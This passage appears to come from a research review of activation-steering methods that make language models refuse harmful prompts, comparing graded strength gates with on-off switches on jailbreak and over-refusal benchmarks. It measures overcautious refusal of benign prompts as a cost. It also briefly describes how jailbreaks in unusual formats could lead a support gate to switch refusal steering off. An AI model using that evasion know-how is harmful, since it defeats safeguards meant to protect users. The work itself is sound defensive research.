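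A switch with a threshold of 0.8 turns on at a raw score of 1.39. After temperature scaling, the same raw score gives a probability of 0.69, so a switch with its threshold moved to 0.69 turns on for the same prompts. A threshold of 0.5 doesn't need to move, because a raw score of 0 gives 0.5 at any temperature. A switch therefore needs only one cut-off and scores that rank prompts in the right order, while a graded gate depends on every value along the curve.

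### A learned controller

A neural network can learn a more flexible mapping than a line or a sigmoid. Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, trained a small controller network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Its input is the set of activations at the prompt's last token from the final third of the model's layers. Its outputs are an overall strength s and a weight between 0 and 1 for each layer. The push at layer l is

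s × (weight for layer l) × α × d

where α is a global strength and d is a refusal direction. To make d, the researchers averaged the model's output embeddings for refusal phrases such as "I cannot", then subtracted the average for phrases such as "Sure".

The controller is trained without steering the model, so it doesn't learn strength from outcomes. Its loss is the squared difference between s and a label, which is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. This loss is lowest when s equals the share of harmful examples among prompts with the same activations. The controller is therefore fitted to the probability of harm, as in DSAS, and would learn the same s for the two phishing prompts if they looked equally harmful.

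The layer weights have no training target, because the loss contains only s. Hegazy and colleagues argue that the weights learn indirectly because both outputs share the hidden layer. Training changes that layer, but it sends no error signal to the final parameters that turn its output into layer weights. Those parameters start at random values, and nothing in the loss moves them towards useful ones. The average weight of 0.509 is consistent with this, because a logistic function gives about 0.5 when its input is near zero.

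Even so, setting every layer's weight to 0.5 lowered refusals on ToxicChat, a collection of toxic user prompts, from 93.0% to 71.8%. The average weight hardly changed, so the total amount of steering probably doesn't explain the drop. The original weights could instead be a random pattern that happened to work well, and retraining the controller from several random starts would test that.

The one setting that Hegazy and colleagues chose by its effect on answers is α. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

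| α | AlpacaEval win rate | Jailbreaks refused | ToxicChat refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 50.0% | 12.2% | 32.0% |
| 0.5 | 49.9% | 28.4% | 45.2% |
| 1.0 | 49.7% | 52.1% | 68.7% |
| 2.0 | 49.8% | 78.9% | 93.0% |
| 4.0 | 42.1% | 81.5% | 95.1% |

With α at the chosen value of 2, the controller did much better than CAST, which refused 46.0% of the ToxicChat prompts and 63.9% of the jailbreaks. Raising α from 0.5 to 2 more than doubled refusals without any change to the controller, so much of the result comes from fitting α to behaviour. Doubling α again stopped few additional jailbreaks, probably because the controller gives most of the remaining ones a strength near zero, which a larger α barely increases.

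The evaluation included no borderline prompts, and the benign training data came from Alpaca, whose everyday instructions are easy to tell from harmful requests. The results therefore don't rule out high over-refusal on harder prompts. The refusal counts may also be too high, because the list of refusal phrases includes "I don't" and "designed to", which also occur in ordinary answers.

Training a mapping on real outcomes is possible but difficult. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to set steering coefficients for models that control robots. The learned policy completed 75% of tasks when training started from the coefficients of a simple feedback controller. Starting from random values reduced success to 65%, and the steering worked worse than the other methods in the comparison. For refusal,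 the outcome is little more than one yes or no per complete answer, which is not much data for training a large network. It makes more sense to fit the mapping's basic shape to doses and labels, then adjust a few constants using the model's answers.

### Prompts unlike the fitting data

All of these mappings can fail on a prompt unlike any in their data, as CAST's gate did on school arithmetic. Calibrating them on familiar prompts does not protect against this.

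COBRAS, the rotation method that Dalili and colleagues tested on truthfulness, deals with it through a second multiplier called the support gate. It measures how close a prompt's last-token activation x is to the examples used to fit the steering. Each example h contributes

e^(−d² / 2b)

where d is the angle between x and h, and b controls how quickly the contribution fades with distance. The method adds up the weighted contributions of the desired examples and does the same for the undesired ones. The product of the two sums is the prompt's support.

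The gate then compares this support with that of familiar reference prompts. Let r be the share of reference prompts that have more support than the new one. The gate is

g = min(1, (1 − r) / (1 − p))

where the operator chooses p, the coverage. With p = 0.7, a prompt at r = 0.6 gets full steering, one at r = 0.85 gets half, and one with less support than every reference prompt gets none. COBRAS multiplies this value by the alignment coefficient described earlier and keeps it for the whole answer. The calibration needs no examples of unfamiliar prompts.

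Dalili and colleagues fitted the steering on TruthfulQA and then tested Llama-3.1-8B on other tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Setting | Truthful and informative | GSM8K accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS without support gate | 68.1 | 1.3 | 48.5 |
| COBRAS with support gate, p = 0.8 | 64.8 | 48.6 | 61.6 |

The gate prevented an almost total loss of arithmetic ability but lowered the score on the target task by about three points. Some loss on that task is unavoidable because the rule also weakens steering on a fraction 1 − p of familiar prompts. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 improved the TruthfulQA score from 62.1% to 66.3% but lowered arithmetic accuracy from 49.7% to 43.6%.

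A simpler version uses only the distance to the 32nd-nearest undesired example, and it works with other steering methods. With constant steering by a difference of means, it brought GSM8K accuracy back up from 15.8% to 48.9%. But this gate is almost an on-off switch, and accuracy is sensitive to its cut-off. Moving the cut-off for COBRAS from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile of the reference distances reduced arithmetic accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. Dalili and colleagues traced the problem to calibrating the gate on activations from questions with answers attached, then running it on the question alone. The main support gate avoids this mismatch by using prompts for both steps.

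### When the unfamiliar prompt is harmful

A support gate could weaken refusal steering on the prompts where it matters most. Jailbreaks often work by being unlike ordinary harmful requests, for instance by using a cipher, a rare language or a long script. Suppose such a prompt needs a strength of 1.5 and the mapping provides it before gating. If the prompt has less support than 97% of the reference prompts and p is 0.7, the gate is 0.1 and the strength falls to 0.15.

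The COBRAS results don't show how often this would happen, because none of the unfamiliar test sets contains harmful requests, but they give some cause for concern. On Llama, the average gate was 50% for Natural Questions and 31% for TriviaQA, two quiz datasets that used the same instruction as TruthfulQA. It was 7% for GSM8K and practically zero for MMLU, which used a different format with worked examples. Dalili and colleagues acknowledge that the gate responds to format as well as subject. An attacker might therefore be able to turn steering off by putting a request in an unusual format. Hegazy and colleagues describe a similar weakness in their controller: a harmful prompt could defeat it by producing activations that look benign.

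Whether the gate is still worth using depends on how often the unsteered model refuses strangely worded harmful requests. If it refuses most of them, leaving it unsteered on unfamiliar prompts is a reasonable default, since most such prompts are probably harmless. If it refuses few, weak support should both reduce the steering and trigger another check, such as a separate safety classifier. Adding known jailbreak formats to the fitting data would also help, but only against similar attacks.

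### A fitting and validation procedure

An operator who wants a graded gate for refusal could proceed as follows.

1. **Divide the data by source.** Keep each jailbreak family and each benign dataset entirely within the fitting, tuning or final test set. A random split would put variants of the same attack on both sides and make every score look familiar. Include prompts that the model already handles correctly.

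2. **Measure doses for harmful and benign prompts.** Use one vector of fixed length and raise the strength until answers break down. Record the interval in which each response flips, and mark the prompts that never flip. The benign doses show how much steering a harmless prompt can take before the model refuses it.

3. **Fit harm and dose separately.** A probe estimates the probability of harm p, corrected for how rare harmful prompts are in real use. The interval method estimates H(a) and B(a), the shares of harmful and benign prompts at a given position that the model refuses at strength a. With the earlier costs of 4 for answering a harmful prompt and 1 for refusing a benign one, the best strength minimises 4p(1 − H(a)) + (1 − p)B(a), plus any cost of damage to the text.

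4. **Replace the result with a simple curve.** A ramp in the probe's score and the refusal position has few constants and behaves predictably at extreme values.

5. **Tune those constants on steered answers.** Score harmful and benign prompts separately, and give a constant strength and a switch the same tuning data and effort. If the switch does as well, the dose estimates are adding nothing.

6. **Test the support gate on its own.** Calibrate it at the token position where it will run. Then compare results with and without it on unfamiliar benign prompts and on jailbreak families that the fitting data didn't include.

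7. **Run the final test once, on close variants.** For each harmful prompt that a model had answered, *PatchBench* generates 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases and misspellings, and 10 benign prompts that share its structure or its alarming words. General benchmarks are no substitute. In those tests, CAST lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy by only 0.07 points, while the share of benign variants that the model didn't refuse fell by 26.3 points. The test set also has to be large enough, since a refusal rate of 90% measured on 100 independent prompts has a standard error of three points.

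## Does graded strength beat a switch on borderline prompts?

Several research groups have compared a graded method with CAST, the best-known switch, and the graded method has usually performed better. But the methods also differed in other ways, such as the direction they steered along, the score they used or the data used to build them. Few of the tests included borderline prompts, and none sorted its results by how close each prompt was to the threshold.

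### AdaSteer and two switches

Zhao and colleagues compared AdaSteer with CAST and InferAligner. AdaSteer sets steering strength from positions along two directions, while the other two turn steering on when a projection passes a threshold. Each cell below gives the average defence success rate over seven attacks, the average compliance rate on XSTest and OKTest, and the win rate on ordinary requests.

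| Setting | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 38.14 / 94.40 / 50.0 | 41.43 / 95.00 / 50.0 | 30.29 / 86.25 / 50.0 |
| CAST | 63.43 / 95.00 / 37.7 | 42.00 / 95.60 / 47.9 | 34.14 / 81.95 / 50.3 |
| InferAligner | 71.86 / 80.45 / 47.2 | 65.86 / 93.40 / 48.8 | 70.71 / 74.45 / 48.5 |
| AdaSteer | 91.86 / 97.85 / 50.0 | 91.71 / 91.10 / 48.4 | 85.86 / 92.80 / 48.3 |

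AdaSteer stopped far more jailbreaks than either switch on all three models. It also answered more benign prompts than either switch on Llama and Gemma, but fewer on Qwen.

CAST seems to have defended Qwen and Gemma poorly because it failed to recognise jailbreaks. It raised defence success by less than one point on Qwen and by about four on Gemma, so its gate probably stayed closed for most jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues similarly explain that CAST separates plainly worded harmful prompts from benign ones, but jailbreaks look benign. A graded gate using the same score would also have steered those prompts too weakly. On Llama, CAST's win rate fell to 37.7%, so the gate also seems to have opened for many harmless requests.

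The paper's two-sentence description of its CAST baseline omits the training data, threshold and strength. Zhao and colleagues chose AdaSteer's final constants using a validation set that included four jailbreak scripts. If they set CAST's threshold using only plain harmful prompts, part of AdaSteer's lead comes from tuning on jailbreaks. They also tried a range of settings for two fixed-strength baselines, but didn't include CAST in that analysis.

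AdaSteer's ablation is a better guide to what grading contributes. Without the compliance term, the method grades its strength by refusal position alone. That version answered about 20 points fewer benign prompts than CAST on Llama and 16 points fewer on Qwen, though 8 points more on Gemma. Grading by refusal position alone therefore did not keep Llama and Qwen from refusing benign prompts. The harmfulness position was mostly what prevented those refusals, and a switch could use it too, by steering only prompts that lie towards the harmful side.

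(One entry in the published table is probably wrong. It gives unsteered Llama a defence rate of 67% against requests translated into other languages, but the average of 38.14% requires 22% if the other six entries are right. CAST's 46% on those requests would then be an improvement, and so would the 44% for Jailbreak Antidote, which looked like a decline when compared with 67%.)

### PatchBench's close variants

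*PatchBench*, published in October 2026, is the most useful comparison for borderline prompts because it tests each method on benign requests that closely resemble harmful ones. The researchers ran about 15,300 harmful prompts through eight open models. For each model, they used an automatic filter, a ranking by a judge model and a final check by hand to select 50 prompts that the model had answered with usable harmful instructions.

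A language model then wrote 29 neighbours of each prompt, 19 harmful and 10 benign. The harmful ones are 10 paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. Five of the benign ones keep the form of the request but replace its purpose with a harmless one, and the other five use its alarming words in a harmless question. The correction score is the percentage of harmful prompts, including the original, that the steered model refuses. The preservation score is the percentage of benign neighbours that it does not refuse.

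Each cell in the next table gives correction, then preservation.

| Model | Unsteered | Constant | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
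| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 | 73.6 / 84.2 | 79.7 / 74.8 |

On three of the four smaller models, AdaSteer beat CAST on both scores. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, it corrected more harmful prompts (88.5% against 81.5%) but preserved fewer benign ones (65.3% against 70.8%). There was the same kind of split on the much larger Llama-4-Scout, with wider gaps. CAST did poorly there even for a switch, because it preserved almost exactly as many benign prompts as constant steering did, but its correction rate on harmful prompts was 18 points lower.

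The Llama-3.1-8B exception may be due to how the benign neighbours were worded. When the researchers repeated the test with neighbours written by GPT-4o instead of Mistral Large, AdaSteer preserved 70.4% of them on that model and CAST 60.6%. AdaSteer was then ahead on both scores on all four smaller models. Averaged over those models, CAST's preservation fell from 80.3% to 73.9% with the new neighbours, while no other steering method changed by more than about two points. Many benign prompts may have scored close to the threshold of CAST's switch, so that small changes in wording carried them across it, but the researchers did not publish the scores needed to check this.

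AlphaSteer, which multiplies a refusal vector by a linear score, beat CAST on both measures on all four smaller models. This is limited evidence that intermediate strengths help, because AlphaSteer is fitted to act like an ideal switch, with full steering on harmful prompts and none on benign ones. Its advantage over CAST could come entirely from a score that better separates harmful prompts from benign ones.

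The benign neighbours also show that word-based tests can miss refusals triggered by a prompt's form. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, AlphaSteer lowered Llama's compliance on XSTest by only about a point, but it lowered the same model's preservation on *PatchBench* by 23 points. Most of that loss came from benign prompts that kept the form of a harmful request, and alarming words caused few of the refusals. AdaSteer's losses on Llama included many of the prompts with alarming words. CAST's losses came mostly from the form of the prompts on Llama and mostly from alarming words on Gemma. How selective a method looks can therefore depend on which kind of borderline prompt a test contains.

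Small gaps in these scores may be due to chance, because each model's results come from 50 original prompts, and variants of one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The published tables have no standard errors. A different set of 50 prompts might reverse AdaSteer's leads over CAST on Qwen, which are 5.4 points in correction and 2.0 in preservation. Its leads on Gemma, 29 and 10 points, are less likely to be due to chance.

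The scoring may also slightly favour either graded steering or the switch. WildGuard, the classifier that labelled each response, agreed with human judges on 92.6% of 202 responses. It missed 11 refusals and labelled four other responses as refusals when they weren't. This bias could differ between methods if partial steering produces more answers that mix refusal with help, which are the hardest to label, though the researchers argue that it is equal for all methods.

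### How selective CAST's gate was

In *PatchBench*, CAST and constant steering use the same refusal vector and strength, so the difference between them comes from the gate. The table shows CAST's change on each measure as a percentage of the change under constant steering. An ideal gate would have 100% in the top row and 0% in the others.

| CAST's share of constant steering's effect | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
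|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in correction | 76% | 61% | 88% | 58% |
| Loss of benign neighbours | 51% | 22% | 53% | 31% |
| Loss of MMLU accuracy | 17% | 5% | 1% | 3% |

The switch removed nearly all of the damage to exam questions but only half to three-quarters of the damage to borderline prompts, where a graded gate is supposed to help.

These figures may understate what a switch can do. CAST used the strength the researchers had chosen for constant steering, where every increase also affects benign prompts. A switch that usually stays off for benign prompts can steer more strongly without affecting most of them. This might have helped a lot on Llama-4-Scout, where constant steering corrected only 62.5% of harmful prompts.

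### Exam accuracy and small pushes

The graded methods did worse than CAST on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −20.81 | −21.62 | −6.20 | −17.20 |
| CAST | −3.44 | −1.16 | −0.07 | −0.52 |
| AdaSteer | −2.50 | −11.85 | −5.81 | −4.00 |
| AlphaSteer | −4.88 | −10.29 | −2.50 | −10.20 |

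CAST lost less than AdaSteer on three models and less than AlphaSteer on all four, possibly because graded methods steer nearly every prompt slightly. Steering too weak to cause a refusal could still change the answer to an exam question on which the model was undecided, whereas a switch that stays off changes nothing. *PatchBench* doesn't report how strongly each method steered the exam questions, so this explanation is an inference.

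Mistral's results fit the explanation best. AdaSteer lowered its preservation on benign neighbours by only 3.2 points but its MMLU score by almost 12, while CAST lowered them by 7.8 and 1.2 points respectively. The graded method did less harm near the boundary and more harm far from it, as weak steering on every prompt would.

But a 12-point loss is large for small pushes to cause, so the pushes on exam questions may have been large. MMLU prompts contain five worked examples and look nothing like the chat requests used to fit AdaSteer's lines, so their positions could fall outside the fitted range and receive a strength at one of the bounds. On Mistral, the line for refusal strength also sloped the wrong way. AlphaSteer's losses may have a similar cause, since its benign data in this test came from two collections of chat requests. When Sheng and colleagues compared the methods using a broader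 set of benign data for AlphaSteer, it preserved Llama's arithmetic score, while CAST reduced the score to zero.

To find out why accuracy dropped, a researcher could record the strength that each exam question receives, then set every strength below a small cut-off to zero and run the exam again. If accuracy recovers, the small strengths caused the drop, and a ramp that reaches exactly zero would fix the problem while keeping intermediate strengths. If accuracy doesn't recover, the problem is how the mapping handles unfamiliar scores.

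### Toxicity with and without a shared setup

DSAS, which scales steering by a probe's probability, has mixed results against CAST on toxic text. In the main comparison by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, CAST reduced toxicity to 11.5% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14.1% on Gemma-2-2B and 11.1% on Qwen2.5-7B. DSAS did better on all three models when it scaled a difference-of-means vector. When it scaled ITI or LinEAS, the result depended on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced toxicity only to 13.8% with ITI and 12.8% with LinEAS, both worse than CAST.

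The gap is widest on Gemma, where the switch, CAST, had almost no effect. Perplexity was 14.83, compared with 14.81 without steering, and MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.01 points of the original. The comparison allowed much more capability loss than this, and a different threshold or score might have come closer to the limit.

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) compares CAST and DSAS under more equal conditions. Both methods used the same difference-of-means vector, at the same layer and on the same tokens, with the same limits on lost capability. The researchers tried a range of strengths for each method and reported the one with the best result within those limits. One task was to reduce toxic text. The other was to stop the model from mentioning a concept, such as babies or clouds, and its score is the percentage of the unsteered model's mentions that remained, averaged over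 seven concepts. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Toxicity, Gemma-3-4B | Toxicity, Qwen3-1.7B | Concepts, Gemma-3-4B | Concepts, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52 | 6.42 | 100 | 100 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 | 64.66 | 66.78 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 | 67.96 | 66.38 |
| CAST with neuron gates | 2.14 | 2.12 | 49.45 | 61.35 |
| DSAS with neuron gates | 0.48 | 2.32 | 53.05 | 59.24 |

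DSAS and CAST each did better in two comparisons. The toxicity scores come from 5,000 generated texts per method, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of nearly 0.4 points, or more if texts from the same prompt tend to score alike. The 0.18-point lead for DSAS on Gemma and the 0.50-point lead for CAST on Qwen could therefore both be noise. The large advantage DSAS had shown on a Gemma model disappeared once both methods used the same vector, layer and budget.

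The last two rows add the paper's proposed gates, which decide separately for each neuron (each entry of the activation) whether to steer it. One gate keeps only neurons that reliably distinguish the unwanted behaviour from the wanted one. The other steers a neuron only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted behaviour. These gates reduced toxicity by another 1.4 to 3.0 points, far more than the choice between CAST and DSAS changed it. The gates are also switches. Fereidouni and colleagues calculate a probability for each neuron and then cut it off at one half. They don't report a version that multiplies each neuron's push by its probability, which would have tested grading directly.

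With the neuron gates, DSAS clearly beats CAST on Gemma's toxicity, at 0.48% compared with 2.14%. The researchers chose one of the gates' settings on that same combination of model, task and method, but the worst value they tried still gave 0.70%, so the tuning doesn't explain the lead. In the other three columns, the two methods are close or CAST is ahead, and each method again wins two of the four.

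None of this directly tests borderline text. Fereidouni and colleagues collected activations only from prompts with toxicity scores below 0.2 or at least 0.5, and they measured toxicity only on prompts from the higher-scoring group.

### A switch that failed with one score and passed with another

Sadeghi and Becker's November 2026 study of abstention shows how much moving a threshold can achieve, though it did not test a graded gate. They required the gate to keep at least 80% of the extra abstentions on uncertain wrong answers, with no more than half the loss of correct answers. The table gives both percentages for Llama-3.1-8B. A stricter threshold steers fewer questions.

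| Threshold (percentile of scores on correctly answered questions) | Benefit kept | Cost paid |
|---|---|---|
| 75th | 91% | 63% |
| 80th | 86% | 59% |
| 85th | 79% | 54% |
| 90th | 70% | 41% |
| 95th | 61% | 22% |
| 97.5th | 54% | 19% |

No threshold met the standard on Llama. The 85th percentile came closest, narrowly missing both criteria. On Qwen3.5-9B, every threshold tried from the 85th to the 95th percentile passed. On Gemma-3-12B, none did, but the total loss from steering there was five correct answers out of 644, so one question could determine whether a threshold passed.

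Sadeghi and Becker also tried a switch that ignored the probe and used the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. On Llama, this switch kept 90% of the benefit with 46% of the downside, and it passed. It failed on Qwen, where the probe had succeeded. Both switches were equally abrupt, so the difference came from the score each one used, and the probe's result on Llama isn't evidence of a limit of switches in general.

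### What else differed in each comparison

The table lists what each comparison held fixed and what varied along with the gate. Its last row covers the experiment on truthful answers in which Dalili and colleagues made COBRAS's graded gate steeper until it was almost a switch.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Varied along with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| AdaSteer and CAST, Zhao and colleagues | Models, test prompts | Score, a second direction, probably layers and tuning data |
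| AdaSteer and CAST, *PatchBench* | Models, test prompts, validation data | Vector, score, benign data, some layers |
| DSAS and CAST, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues | Models, test prompts, capability budget | Score, configuration of each method |
| DSAS and CAST, Fereidouni and colleagues | Vector, layer, tokens, capability budget | Score |
| Steep and gradual COBRAS gates | Vector, score, layers | Average strength |

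*PatchBench* tried to treat the methods equally, but their setups still differed considerably. CAST's refusal vector came from harmless prompts with different endings attached, while AdaSteer's and AlphaSteer's came from harmful prompts that the model had refused or answered. CAST built its condition vector from activations averaged over all of a prompt's tokens, with Alpaca's everyday instructions as the safe examples. AdaSteer read only the last token, and its benign examples came from Alpaca and a second collection. All the methods steered the middle layers, but AdaSteer's compliance term acted on the last quarter of the layers. Any of these differences could account for a gap of several points.

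The COBRAS experiment comes closest to changing only the gate's shape. The gradual gate at its default steepness did better than the nearly abrupt one on all three models, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. This gain is far smaller than AdaSteer's over CAST. Changing the steepness also changed the average amount of steering, which could explain some or all of the gain in the COBRAS experiment.

### A test that would isolate the gate

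A decisive experiment would use one probe, one refusal vector and one set of layers, and change only the function between the score and the strength. The probe should read each prompt once, before any steering, so that the push can't alter the score. The formula behind the gate in *Dr. No*, with the probe's raw score s as its input, can then supply every version:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − τ)/T))

A temperature T close to zero makes the gate a switch at the threshold τ. A moderate T makes it graded, and a very large T results in half-strength steering on every prompt.

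The gates must be compared at the same average strength, because otherwise one may do better just by steering more. The four invented prompts in the opening section happen to meet this condition. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.05 and a full strength of 2, the switch and the graded gate both apply an average push of 1.0. On real traffic the averages would not match by chance, because the many benign prompts with low scores each get a small push under a graded gate and none under a switch. The researcher would adjust the full strength until the averages agreed on tuning data with a fixed mix of prompts, then repeat the comparison at several averages to trace the whole trade-off.

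A graded gate and an on-off switch with the same overall average strength still steer different prompts. A randomised switch removes that difference by applying the full push with probability g, the gate value, and no push otherwise. Its average strength then equals the graded gate's at every score, but it never applies a partial push. The table shows what would happen to a prompt with g = 0.45 when the full push has strength 2, if the model refuses once the push reaches the required dose.

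| Gate | Push | Refusals if the required dose is 0.8 | Refusals if the required dose is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.9 every time | 100% | 0% |
| Randomised switch | 2.0 in 45% of runs | 45% | 45% |
| Ordinary switch at 0.5 | None | 0% | 0% |

No operator would want to use a randomised switch, but it tests whether steering at partial strength achieves anything that the same amount of steering, applied only at full strength, would not.

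The researcher should then group the results by two measures of distance from the boundary. The first is the gap between the prompt's score and the threshold. All the gates should give similar results far from the threshold, so a difference there would suggest an error in the matching. The second is the required dose, which the researcher can measure in a separate run by steering each prompt at increasing strengths.

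Within a narrow band of scores, a graded gate can beat the switches only if harmful prompts tend to need less steering than benign ones before the model refuses. The number to report for each band is therefore the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on benign ones. If this difference is larger for the graded gate than for either switch near the threshold, intermediate strength is useful there.

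Such a test needs more borderline prompts than existing tests contain. If two gates give different outcomes on 15% of the benign prompts in one band, it takes about 470 independent prompts in that band to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in their refusal rates at the usual 5% significance level. *PatchBench* has 500 benign neighbours per model, but they come from 50 originals and cover the whole range of scores. OR-Bench has enough benign prompts, though someone would have to check the selected ones by hand because a small share of the collection is harmful. Human judges or a three-way classifier should also count partial refusals separately, since a partial push might produce them.

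For abstention, a rough comparison of graded strength with a switch could be made without generating any new answers. Sadeghi and Becker generated answers to the same 4,000 questions without steering and at half, one, two and four times their standard strength. They worked out the results for other thresholds by choosing between the saved steered and unsteered answers to each question. The same method could simulate a graded gate with several steps, by giving each question the saved answer at the strength assigned to its probe score. The results could then be compared with those of a switch at the same average strength.
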